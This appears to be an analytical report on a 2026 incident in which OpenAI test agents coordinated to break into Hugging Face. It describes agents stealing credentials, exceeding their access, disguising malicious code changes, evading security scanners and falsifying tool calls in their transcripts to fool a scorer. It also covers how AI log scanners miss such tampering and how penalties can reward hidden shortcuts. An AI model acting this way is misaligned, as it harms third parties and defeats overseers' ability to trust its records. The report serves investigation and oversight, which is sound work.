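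These signs look more obvious in a list than they did at the time, as Wohlstetter found with Pearl Harbor. OpenAI's staff were also dealing with many other alerts and tests. But the table does not depend entirely on hindsight, because people inside the company had identified the message board twice before the outage. Part of the failure was in passing on what they knew. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

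There is less evidence from this period than from July. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and none of the messages that agents lost when OpenAI replaced Artifactory that day. But OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

OpenAI learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face almost by chance. According to blogger Simon Willison's timeline, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI found some credentials during an internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them in the attack.

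Four days earlier, Hugging Face had published a description of an attack by an unknown group of agents. OpenAI had held those agents' transcripts all along. Matching credentials connected the transcripts to the attack. The description alone had not been enough to connect them, although it mentioned autonomous agents and gave the right weekend.

### What each record could show

No single record would have been enough to explain the intrusion.

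| Record | What investigators could learn from it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own logs | Which systems the agents reached, and many of the effects | Who the agents were and what they wanted |
| Logs from the outside sandbox | The commands behind many of the requests | Reasoning, and anything the agents did elsewhere |
| Agents' transcripts | Instructions, reasoning and plans that came to nothing | Lasting effects, and parts lost in resets |
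| Message board | How discoveries and orders spread | Private reasoning, and messages sent by other routes |

METR found about 700 agents, but Hugging Face's records did not show how many there were. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single "autonomous AI agent" that rebuilt its tools and carried on each time it had to restart in a new sandbox. This apparent persistence was probably, at least in part, the work of many agents that took tools and findings from a shared board.

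Hugging Face also could not explain why the activity fell by about half on 12 July. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 that morning. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. An investigator who had only Hugging Face's logs might have credited the drop to the company's defences.

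The two sides also differ on motive. In the summary that Schneier on Security reprints, Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to cheat on the test and had expected to find the test's models, datasets and solutions on the Hugging Face platform. This was a good inference without access to the agents' reasoning, since they did open datasets of solutions. METR could read that reasoning. It had analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, and each agent could be given several motives.

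| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Useful credentials or shared systems | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

METR had each agent labeled with one main motive. About 60% were labeled as wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as wanting solutions or transcripts. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, and the two motives overlap, because an agent might read another agent's transcript to learn how the scorer had judged it. So the exact percentages are doubtful, but the table is good evidence that Hugging Face's explanation was incomplete.

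Transcripts can also show what agents chose not to do. One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It wrote that it should hold back because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept exploring with stolen credentials. Another recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Hugging Face's logs would show no deletion by the first agent and no activity at all by the second, but they would not show that either had made a decision.

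Agents' transcripts are unreliable evidence of the damage. METR took some of the technical details of the break-in from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines, so its agreement with them on those points is not independent confirmation. The accounts also differ in places. METR reports that on 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, while OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 that day. METR and OpenAI may be describing different finds or counting the same one differently.

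A third reconstruction used traces that the agents had left in public, not either company's private records. Researchers from the startup Parse and several other organisations published it on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. The agents had stored code in pieces on a link-shortening service, with each link holding one piece and the address of the next. The researchers collected the links from the days of the attack, followed the chains and put together more than 80,000 payloads, mostly scripts that the agents had tried to run.

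Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched its own findings and described them as duplicates of ones it already had. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of links, which had been open to anyone for over two months. Even if the payloads were duplicates, the links were a separate problem because they contained access keys and other sensitive data. Hugging Face had already cancelled the keys.

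Swarm traces also reports events the companies had not made public, such as agents searching Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test. If the searches returned any messages, that exposure was an impact, even though a list of customers' data would not include it. To confirm what the agents read, investigators would need Slack's access records or the output the scripts sent back.

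The public trail is valuable partly because neither company selected it. It independently supports one of the stranger details in OpenAI's report. At first, the agents could only open web pages, so they put code in a very long web address and had a screenshot service load it. The service ran the code, and the agents read the results from the screenshot.

### Who controlled the evidence

One could object that OpenAI, the company under investigation, controlled too much of METR's work. OpenAI set the dates, chose and supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited that report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others.

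The investigators' agreed questions did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, how far the security breach went, or how well OpenAI had handled it. The account of the warning signs from May to early July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

METR responds to some of this in its report. It took no payment apart from the free computing. It says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. It also calls OpenAI very forthcoming and notes that the company twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had complained about. If the investigation had ended after the first visit, it would have relied on less than a third of the relevant activity.

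METR also acknowledges informal pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies. It depends on those relationships and did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Redaction limits what readers can check, but the investigators had still seen the original text. The power to select data is a different problem because it limits what the investigators themselves could find. The test with 100 messages partly guards against this, since a missing transcript would leave messages without an author. But OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the board, so the test could not reveal an agent that was missing from both. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had.

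Hugging Face's account has a similar weakness because the company wrote the timeline itself, although it hired outside forensic specialists. In July, noze pointed out that no independent analysis of the company's findings had appeared. The later work at OpenAI and the public links support much of the account, but they do less to confirm what the agents did not touch, because the evidence for that comes mostly from Hugging Face's own logs.

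The dates that OpenAI set also left a gap in METR's check of the message board. The investigation stopped at 13 July, but agents kept breaking into more of OpenAI's systems. By 19 July they had administrator control of the cluster that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. METR thinks agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in a way that matters, because they had little reason to and METR saw them try to delete some and fail. But those attempts came before the agents had administrator control, and METR had no transcripts from the days when they might have succeeded.

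## Can AI be trusted to read the logs?

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to work through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read two million tokens of ordinary English, or about 1.5 million words. If every transcript were that long, reading them all would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators' analysis agents process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read the same text once in under seven minutes.

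METR believes a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the same time without AI. It estimates that the API credits for using a hosted model came to about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The logs were noisy as well as long, which made them harder to read. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, they filled with thousands of lines of incoherent text, and the agents kept repeating actions that had already succeeded. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that published a post-mortem of the attack, lists both among the signs of an AI attacker, so this noise can help identify one.

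Hugging Face's staff also found scattered benchmark code that they could not tell apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's access. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, according to a commentary for the training organisation SANS by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem. Lee prefers rebuilding to reconstructing an attack path that the agents may have partly made up. Rebuilding makes the machines safe again, but it can't show what the agents read or copied beforehand.

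### How a scan works

Dubois and colleagues call any automated method for finding a pattern in logs a scanner. A keyword search is a simple one. Many newer scanners give a language model part of a transcript and a written question about it. Inspect Scout, an open-source library, and Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, help researchers run such scans over large numbers of transcripts. A careful scan has five steps:

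1. **Define the behaviour.** "Did the agent misbehave?" is too vague to score. Dubois and colleagues suspected that refusals were lowering models' scores on hacking tests. After reading some transcripts, they wrote four categories: an earnest attempt, a partial refusal, avoidance without an open refusal, and a persistent refusal.
2. **Label a sample by hand.** People read some transcripts and record the right answer, ideally without seeing the scanner's. The sample should include every category and the borderline cases. If the behaviour is rare, a broad scan can first find enough possible examples to label.
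3. **Run the classifier.** Models often overlook things in the middle of a long text, so it helps to split transcripts into pieces. It also helps to ask for an explanation and the relevant lines before the verdict, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there.
4. **Measure its errors.** Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the scanner flags. Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it correctly leaves alone.
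5. **Read the hits and a random sample of the misses.** Here a miss is any transcript the scanner did not flag. Reading the hits exposes false alarms, but only the unflagged transcripts can show what the scanner overlooked.

In the refusal example, the researchers compared the scanner's labels with human labels on 400 samples. The scanner chose the right category out of four 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether a refusal had occurred, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.998 out of 1. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in connection with this test, so it isn't clear which model produced the scores.

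Refusals are easy to detect because a model that refuses usually writes that it is refusing, so one researcher could label them without a panel. Validation still showed that the definition missed some models that had abandoned the task while claiming it was unsolvable. The researchers added this behavior to the avoidance category and reran the scanner. Kirgis and colleagues advise checking the final definition on transcripts that weren't used to write it, because testing on the ones that shaped it can make the scanner look more accurate than it is.

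Results for refusals are weak evidence of how well a scanner detects behaviour that an agent is trying to hide. Dubois and colleagues note that scanners detect some signals well, such as open talk of cheating, but that their performance varies with the context. They recommend revalidating a scanner whenever its underlying model changes, even if the new model is more capable.

METR's results show why someone has to read the hits. A scan for agents that considered warning humans about the attack returned ten examples, of which three to six were real. A pattern search for reports from the agents' tripwires found 351 entries, and METR expects most to be false alarms.

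The sample of unflagged transcripts has to be fairly large. Suppose a scanner flags 96 of 1,300 transcripts, and people read 100 of the other 1,204 and find nothing. The scanner could still have missed up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts, or some 35, at 95% confidence. If each transcript takes 100 hours to read in full, a small team can't do even this check. People can read selected passages instead, but the person or tool that selects them may miss the same things as the scanner.

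Using AI to read logs works well when people can check all of its important conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues used Docent to study a benchmark in which agents act as airline customer service staff. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Then they gave two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full transcripts and the official answers, but not the benchmark's verdicts, and asked whether each result deserved a pass. After checking every task by hand, the researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. Removing these raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Checking everything by hand was feasible with 50 tasks, but METR had far more material and much less time.

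### What METR's analysis agents got wrong

METR ran twelve scans over all its transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. Analysis agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, looked further into a few transcripts, and wrote up their conclusions.

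METR caught several errors by analysis agents, some of them late. One agent missed a large amount of data while making an early draft of a figure, and the investigators didn't realise this for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Ordinary programs can catch some such mistakes, for instance by comparing the number of records behind a chart with the number in the source.

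Errors of judgement are harder to catch. A July agent had proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code under a false description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the case did not clearly state that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first write-up might have been too harsh. It pointed out that the July agent had approval from other agents on the message board and might have believed that it had the owner's approval too.

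A break-in is not authorised just because other intruders approved it. METR has no specific evidence that either analysis agent played down the deception on purpose, but it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the perspective of the agent it was reading about. A second opinion from the same model therefore made the account more lenient instead of correcting the first.

The most serious miss was that METR's first scan for deception did not detect that agents had falsified tool calls in the transcripts. The investigators discovered the falsification on their third visit, while following up on that scan, and added a scan for tampering. The new scan led them to at least 96 transcripts with falsified calls but still missed some, including one from the agent that had founded the message board, even though that agent had openly described its test in its reasoning. METR thinks the main cause is that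 the classifier struggled to follow the falsification, which is complex and happens in background processes.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Better prompts helped somewhat. But the analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not highlight the most important findings. METR did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve scans, including the one on evading security checks, so it could have missed correct findings there.

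Some critics object that AI judges have the same problems as AI agents, so someone then has to evaluate the judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still grade transcripts competently, because looking for one behaviour in a fixed stretch of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. METR's experience partly supports them. When METR told an agent to search the transcripts for anything interesting, many of the agent's claims did not hold up when checked, though it did find some real conflicts between agents. The reply is less convincing for falsified tool calls, because an agent may set up the trick in one place and use it much later. A reader who sees only one stretch of the transcript may then find nothing wrong.

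### Reading a suspect's own words

The agent under investigation wrote much of the transcript, and a language model can't reliably separate text it should examine from text it should act on. Dubois and colleagues found that scanners sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of grading it. They fixed this in their example by marking the transcript's boundaries and stating the scanner's job more clearly.

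Nobody had planned that confusion, but an agent that expected an AI reader could try to mislead that reader on purpose, either with instructions addressed to it or with a reasonable-sounding excuse beside each harmful action. The excuses may be more dangerous because they look like ordinary reasoning, whereas investigators can search for suspicious instructions. The lenient account of the malicious change shows that an agent's version of events can influence a reader even when the agent isn't writing for one.

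One precaution is to run the scan twice, once on the whole transcript and once on only the tool calls and their outputs. If the verdicts on a passage differ, a person should read it, because the agent's commentary may have affected the result. The agent's writing can still influence the second scan, since outputs can include files and messages it wrote earlier. The full scan is still needed because the commentary is the best evidence of intent.

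METR had a further problem because the model it used to read the logs, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran some of the attacking agents. Those agents had cooperated in activity that they knew was out of bounds. METR cannot rule out that its analysis agents lied or gave a deliberately misleading picture. It adds that reading about agents that collude may have made collusion more salient to them. METR noticed no specific lies but isn't confident that it would have noticed any.

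An AI model can also be too lenient when it reads logs from its own or similar models, even without lying. Dubois and colleagues cite research in which AI graders favoured their own outputs or those of similar models. Using a model from another company to read the logs reduces this risk, though models from different companies can still miss the same things. Investigators could measure the bias by planting transcripts of known misconduct, some from the model reading the logs and some from other models, and comparing how many of each it finds. A capable model might recognise the planted transcripts as a test, so they should look as much like the real ones as possible.

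### Correcting the count

A scanner's count is not the true number of cases, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If investigators know the scanner's error rates, they can estimate the true rate. The observed rate has two parts:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is real cases that the scanner caught, and the second is clean transcripts that it wrongly flagged. Solving for the true rate gives:

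true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In METR's case, 96 of about 1,300 transcripts is 7.4%. METR did not publish the scan's sensitivity or specificity, so suppose they were 80% and 99%:

(0.074 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.064 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 8%

That is about 105 transcripts. The scanner would have caught 84 of them, missed 21 and wrongly flagged 12 clean ones. The corrected total is close to the original 96 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and other assumptions give very different totals.

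| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate | Transcripts out of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 9.2% | 120 |
| 80% | 99% | 8.1% | 105 |
| 80% | 95% | 3.2% | 41 |
| 50% | 100% | 14.8% | 192 |
| 50% | 99% | 13.0% | 169 |

Because of the base-rate problem, a small change in specificity matters a lot when a behaviour is rare. At 92% specificity, the formula gives a negative rate, because the scanner would have flagged about 104 transcripts even if no agent had falsified anything, and it flagged fewer than that. A negative result means that an assumed error rate is probably wrong.

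The rows with 100% specificity may be closest to METR's situation. METR counted only the 96 transcripts that still showed clear evidence of falsified calls after follow-up analysis, which should have removed most false alarms. METR also expects the true share to be somewhat higher than its count.

The error rates are also estimates. If a scanner catches 16 of 20 known cases, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the real figure could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. With 99% specificity, the true rate could then be between about 7% and 12%.

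The formula also can't correct for cases unlike the ones used to test the scanner. All the successful falsification METR found was small in scale and easy to recognise. If a scanner caught 80% of such cases but almost none of the well-hidden ones, the corrected rate would cover only the obvious kind. The formula doesn't identify the 21 transcripts the scanner missed, either.

### When the model refuses to read

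Hugging Face first tried to read its logs with leading models through their makers' commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked requests that contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face said such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that this choice drew more attention than the attack, because GLM 5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

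Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company. It says the analysis took hours instead of days. Its notice gives no error rate, so there is better evidence for the model's speed than for its accuracy.

METR met the same obstacle inside OpenAI, where safeguards against hacking interfered with its use of GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave it access without them. METR calls this access crucial to its work. METR could ask OpenAI in person, but a company in the middle of an attack may not get an answer from the model's maker in time.

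There is still a good case for the safeguards, because a defender who asks why an exploit failed sends much the same request as an attacker who wants to repair it, and the answer helps both. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking for the July test. METR did not investigate what would have happened with them on, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. Safeguards similar to those that delayed Hugging Face's investigation might therefore have prevented much of the damage.

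Hugging Face writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary that is more critical of the refusals, accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. The difficult requests are those that are criminal or legitimate depending on who sends them.

AI companies have started to deal with this by checking who the user is. SC Media describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, programmes that restrict the companies' most capable hacking models to approved users. These programmes could help defenders who get approval before an attack, but a small organisation may not think to apply until it needs the model.

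Writing for SANS, Lee argues that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise advises investigators to test their tools on real malicious material in advance and to keep a model they can run themselves. Keeping such a model ready costs money and takes staff time, and attackers can download the same model. Hugging Face's case suggests the preparation is worth it for any company that would have to read thousands of hostile commands quickly.

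Hugging Face knew that the hosted models had refused, but a refusal is easier to overlook in an automated scan. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes decline to assess a transcript, and a badly written program might record this as "nothing found". Suppose 40 of 1,000 passages contain attack commands and the safeguards block 30 of those. A scan that treats refusals as clean would find at most ten of the 40, and the 30 it missed might include the worst. Investigators should count refused passages as unread and give them to another model or a person.

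## Have agents falsified their own records?

METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined from the July incident, or about 7%. These transcripts include commands that the agent did not run, or outputs that the commands did not produce. All the cases METR found were small tests, and it found no agent that had succeeded in changing or deleting earlier entries in its transcript.

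### From interest to success

Far more agents showed interest in altering their transcripts than succeeded in doing so. METR found clear interest in at least 20% (roughly 260) of the agents it studied. It expects the true share to be higher, because the classifier seems to have used a narrow definition of the behaviour. Some earlier estimates were about 50%, but these used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

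At least a dozen agents worked on the techniques behind the 96 cases, and nearly a hundred repeated their results. One agent shared a working method on the message board on the afternoon of 9 July, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified a tool call. At least three others seem to have falsified one independently a little earlier, although METR's estimated times could be wrong.

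The 7% is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent working alone would try this. It also applies only to agents that used the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 had run and none outside METR's set had falsified anything, the share of all agents that did would be about 0.5%. METR could not check the other agents because it did not have their transcripts.

The tests could end an agent's own run. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first falsified a tool call. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent then warned the others to stop a particular experiment. METR could not confirm that the experiment had caused the failures.

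METR could recognise the tests because the agents had made the false outputs obvious. In one case a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but in the transcript it immediately returned "SPOOFTEST". An agent that wanted to deceive a reader would have chosen a more plausible output.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that models sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs or message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Yet METR found its 96 cases in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two accounts could both be right if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, or if OpenAI was not counting harmless tests. METR's account is better evidence on whether the transcripts contain false entries, because it gives a count and describes examples.

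### Whom the agents wanted to fool

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the hidden string. They expected the scorer to find where the string first appeared in their transcripts and to fail any agent that had not obtained it through the specified flaw. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its strings, so they could have got full marks by submitting them.

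This mistaken belief explains why the agents wanted both to fake tool calls and to change earlier log entries. A false tool call could make it look as if an agent had obtained the string properly, but it could not remove an earlier entry showing that the agent had already seen it. The agents called an agent with such an entry "poisoned", and poisoned agents looked for ways to change the record. Some edited or deleted copies of logs they could reach, although they usually understood that a scorer would probably use a different record. One considered writing an entire false transcript, hoping the scorer would use it instead of the real one.

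The agents showed no interest in falsifying their chain of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR does not know why they overlooked this, but suspects that their training may have played a part. Their motive is unusually well documented as a result, because they explicitly described their plans to deceive the scorer in the same transcripts they hoped to falsify.

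Signs that agents hid their activity from people were rare and weak. In the clearest cases, agents gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions, such as the false description of a change to Hugging Face's private code. Another agent uploaded a malicious settings file labelled "standalone metadata test". A third agent had several stolen Hugging Face credentials and picked one whose account looked well established, so that a dataset's owner would be more likely to approve its request. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

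The agents thought much more often about getting past automated security checks. For example, one agent noticed that a scanner was rejecting files that contained a stolen credential, and planned to disguise part of the text. The attempts METR saw were short-sighted, each meant to get the agent past whatever was blocking its next step.

One incident gives some support to the reassuring idea that the agents were willing to deceive programs but not people. An agent with access to someone's email credentials considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board first, another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

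However, the agents may have ignored human readers mainly because they did not expect any. They went to great trouble to mislead the scorer, the one reader they did expect. We cannot infer from their behaviour in July what they would have done if they had expected a person to investigate them. A false entry can also mislead people whatever its author intended, because an investigator reads the same transcript as the scorer.

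### Noise, decoys and tampering

Three explanations are possible when an agent's record gives a false impression, and investigators have documented two of them in the July incident.

| Explanation | Clearest example from July | Documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that happened to mislead | Agents set off their own trip-wires and sent false reports about the scorer | Yes |
| Decoys meant to mislead | None | No |
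| Tampering with the record | At least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls | Yes |

Some agents triggered their own trip-wires during testing by opening the file with the hidden string. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its test had caused confusion and that it needed to correct the mistake immediately. Someone who read only the message board could mistake the reports these tests produced for attempts to deceive the other agents. On 13 July another agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under someone else's name and set off an action nobody wanted.

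The disguised code changes were deceptive, but they were not decoys, because they did not draw attention to anything else. METR scanned for agents deceiving humans and evading security checks, but not specifically for decoys, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that there were none.

The small tests count as tampering because they left false entries in the transcript. METR found no case in which an agent used a series of false entries to support a claim of success, and OpenAI had no scorer that would have read them. The evidence therefore shows that agents could falsify their records and had the goal of deceiving a scorer, but not that they deceived one.

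### Other cases from 2026

Agents had hidden their actions before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. The total also includes sandbox escapes and agents that gave themselves extra permissions, so it is not a count of cover-ups. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which such an incident could have occurred.

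Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes rates of attempted concealment. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, and none by the final version.

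The system card describes several ways in which the model gave a false impression.

| What the model did | What someone would see without the transcript |
|---|---|
| Edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the project's change history | No sign of an edit |
| Inserted security flaws into software that it was supposed to check, then reported them as discoveries | Real flaws with a false origin |
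| Tried to post a comment online, with a message that this was only a "dry run" | A harmless rehearsal |
| Accidentally saw the answer to its task in forbidden records, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion | A plausible estimate |
| Used macros (small automated scripts) that the task forbade, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none | Code that seems to follow the rules |

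The planted flaws are especially hard for an investigator to recognise as planted, because checking the software would confirm only that they exist. Only an earlier copy of the software or a record of the agent's edits would show where they came from. Anthropic saw this happen only in a sandbox, never in software that people were using. The attempt to post a comment failed because the system blocked the command, and the model then claimed that the attempt had been an accident. Anthropic puts the rate of clearly dishonest behaviour of these two kinds at fewer than two in a million completions.

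In these cases the transcript still contained evidence of what the model had done. The July agents falsified the transcript itself, which is harder to detect by reading it.

The July share of 7% is more than 70,000 times Anthropic's upper limit of one in a million, but the two figures describe very different situations. Anthropic's figure comes from ordinary use by its staff, while METR's comes from long runs in which many agents had impossible tasks, a strong reason to cheat and shared instructions for falsifying tool calls. Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more common where it is more obvious to the model that they are possible.

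### What the counts would miss

None of these counts includes concealment that worked. METR acknowledges that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. But it sees a large gap between the crude tests it found and falsification that removes all evidence of itself. If agents had been managing the latter, METR would have expected to find some cases in between, such as an agent that falsified a few outputs convincingly but left signs of having done so.

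This argument depends on how many such cases there would have been and how easily METR could have noticed them. The table gives the probability that METR would have noticed none, assuming it had the same chance of noticing each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of noticing each case | If there were 5 cases | If there were 20 | If there were 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
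| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |

If METR had a 50% chance of noticing each in-between case, its argument would be strong even if there were only five such cases. If the chance were 10%, METR could easily have missed all of five cases, but probably not all of 50. METR did not measure this chance, but its scan overlooked some of the obvious tests, and more convincing falsifications would have been harder to find. The misses may also not have been independent, because if the classifier could not follow a particular technique, it might have missed every case that used it.

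Several facts support METR's argument. Before an agent could falsify a tool call, it had to take steps that were visible in its transcript. The agents also discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and announced their successes on the board. METR saw no message announcing a more ambitious success, though it did not search thoroughly for one. The techniques improved gradually between 9 and 11 July, as METR assumes, and agents left tests behind at each stage.

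On the other hand, agents shared the techniques as ready-made packages, so an agent could have gone straight from a test to serious use, without any cases in between. It would most likely have done this just before submitting its answer, when it needed to convince the scorer, and some of METR's transcripts break off before the end. METR's scans also picked up less about how agents submitted their answers than METR would have expected.

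Many of the most active agents probably never reached that point, because they stopped together early on 12 July. That makes widespread serious falsification less likely, but the lack of such cases is therefore weak evidence of what the agents would have done with more time. METR's evidence makes hundreds of serious falsifications by 13 July unlikely, but it could have missed a handful.

The argument is weaker for attempts to delete earlier records, because a successful deletion removes the evidence. Some agents hoped to trigger a reset of their container, which would have wiped the latest part of the transcript and the agent's own memory of it. METR is relatively confident that no agent had succeeded by 13 July, because the agents had a long history of failed attempts and their messages about those attempts remained on the board.

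In METR's random sample of 100 messages, two came from an agent whose transcript had lost the relevant period in a reset. The agent later saw messages it had written but did not remember sending. The board showed that part of the transcript was missing, but not whether anyone had caused the gap on purpose. METR also saw weak evidence that agents experimenting with false tool calls had accidentally caused some resets and so destroyed part of the record.

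Anthropic can partly address this problem because it can examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. When Claude Mythos Preview added the false line about macros, its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but Anthropic's tools picked up signs that the model was thinking about how to mislead one. This evidence does not depend on the model admitting anything, but Anthropic did not test whether that internal activity affected what the model wrote.

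Testing before release can miss concealment too. Anthropic tested an early version of the model for 24 hours before allowing its staff to use it as an agent, but found the most worrying behaviour only by monitoring later use inside the company. The early version was also better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing. A new model that produces fewer detected cover-ups may therefore be more honest or just better at hiding them.

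### After 13 July

According to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access on 19 July, after the period that METR studied. They did so using signing keys and code they found in Artifactory's cache, where earlier agents had left them. The agents then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

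METR had no transcripts from those days and cannot rule out that agents succeeded in editing their records then. Agents could also have altered transcripts from before 13 July if their new access reached the systems where OpenAI stored them, because METR did not receive any transcripts until late July. OpenAI gave an assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, but its staff may not have noticed any changes an agent made.

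## Could training teach agents to leave misleading trails?

In July 2026 the agents learned from one another how to falsify tool calls during a single test. Training could have a longer-lasting effect because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer grades each attempt, and the training program makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If attempts that mislead the scorer get higher scores, the model becomes more likely to mislead, even if no developer wanted that.

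### How a penalty can reward hiding

A shortcut here means a way to get a good score without doing the task as intended, such as copying the answer. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, but the scorer takes off 2 points when it notices. If v is the shortcut's visibility, meaning the chance that the scorer notices it, then:

average return = 1 − 2v

| Visibility | Return from the shortcut | Return from abstaining |
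|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | +0.6 | 0 |

An agent whose shortcuts are visible 80% of the time can raise its average return from −0.6 to 0 by giving them up. It can also raise its return to +0.6 by hiding them well enough that they are visible only 20% of the time. Training can reward either change, and the result depends partly on which one the model happens to try. A model that is always equally open about its shortcuts would probably learn to stop taking them.

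A larger penalty deters more shortcuts, but it also increases the benefit of hiding them. If the scorer takes off 9 points, a shortcut raises the agent's expected score only when its visibility is below about 11%. Lowering visibility from 20% to 5% raises the shortcut's expected score by 0.3 points under the smaller penalty and by 1.35 under the larger one.

Avoiding the shortcut earns 0 only if the agent can't do the task properly. If honest work would earn the point 70% of the time, a shortcut with a 2-point penalty earns more on average only when its visibility is below 15%. Agents therefore have the most opportunity to gain from hidden shortcuts on impossible tasks.

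### Penalties on written reasoning

If the scorer reads the chain of thought, an agent can make a shortcut less visible by not mentioning it. OpenAI studied this in March 2025, and the blogger thezvi lists the main findings in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Models often took complex shortcuts in realistic coding tasks, and a monitor that read their reasoning could detect this far more accurately than one that saw only their actions. But penalising the reasoning directly could quickly teach models to hide their intent and keep cheating.

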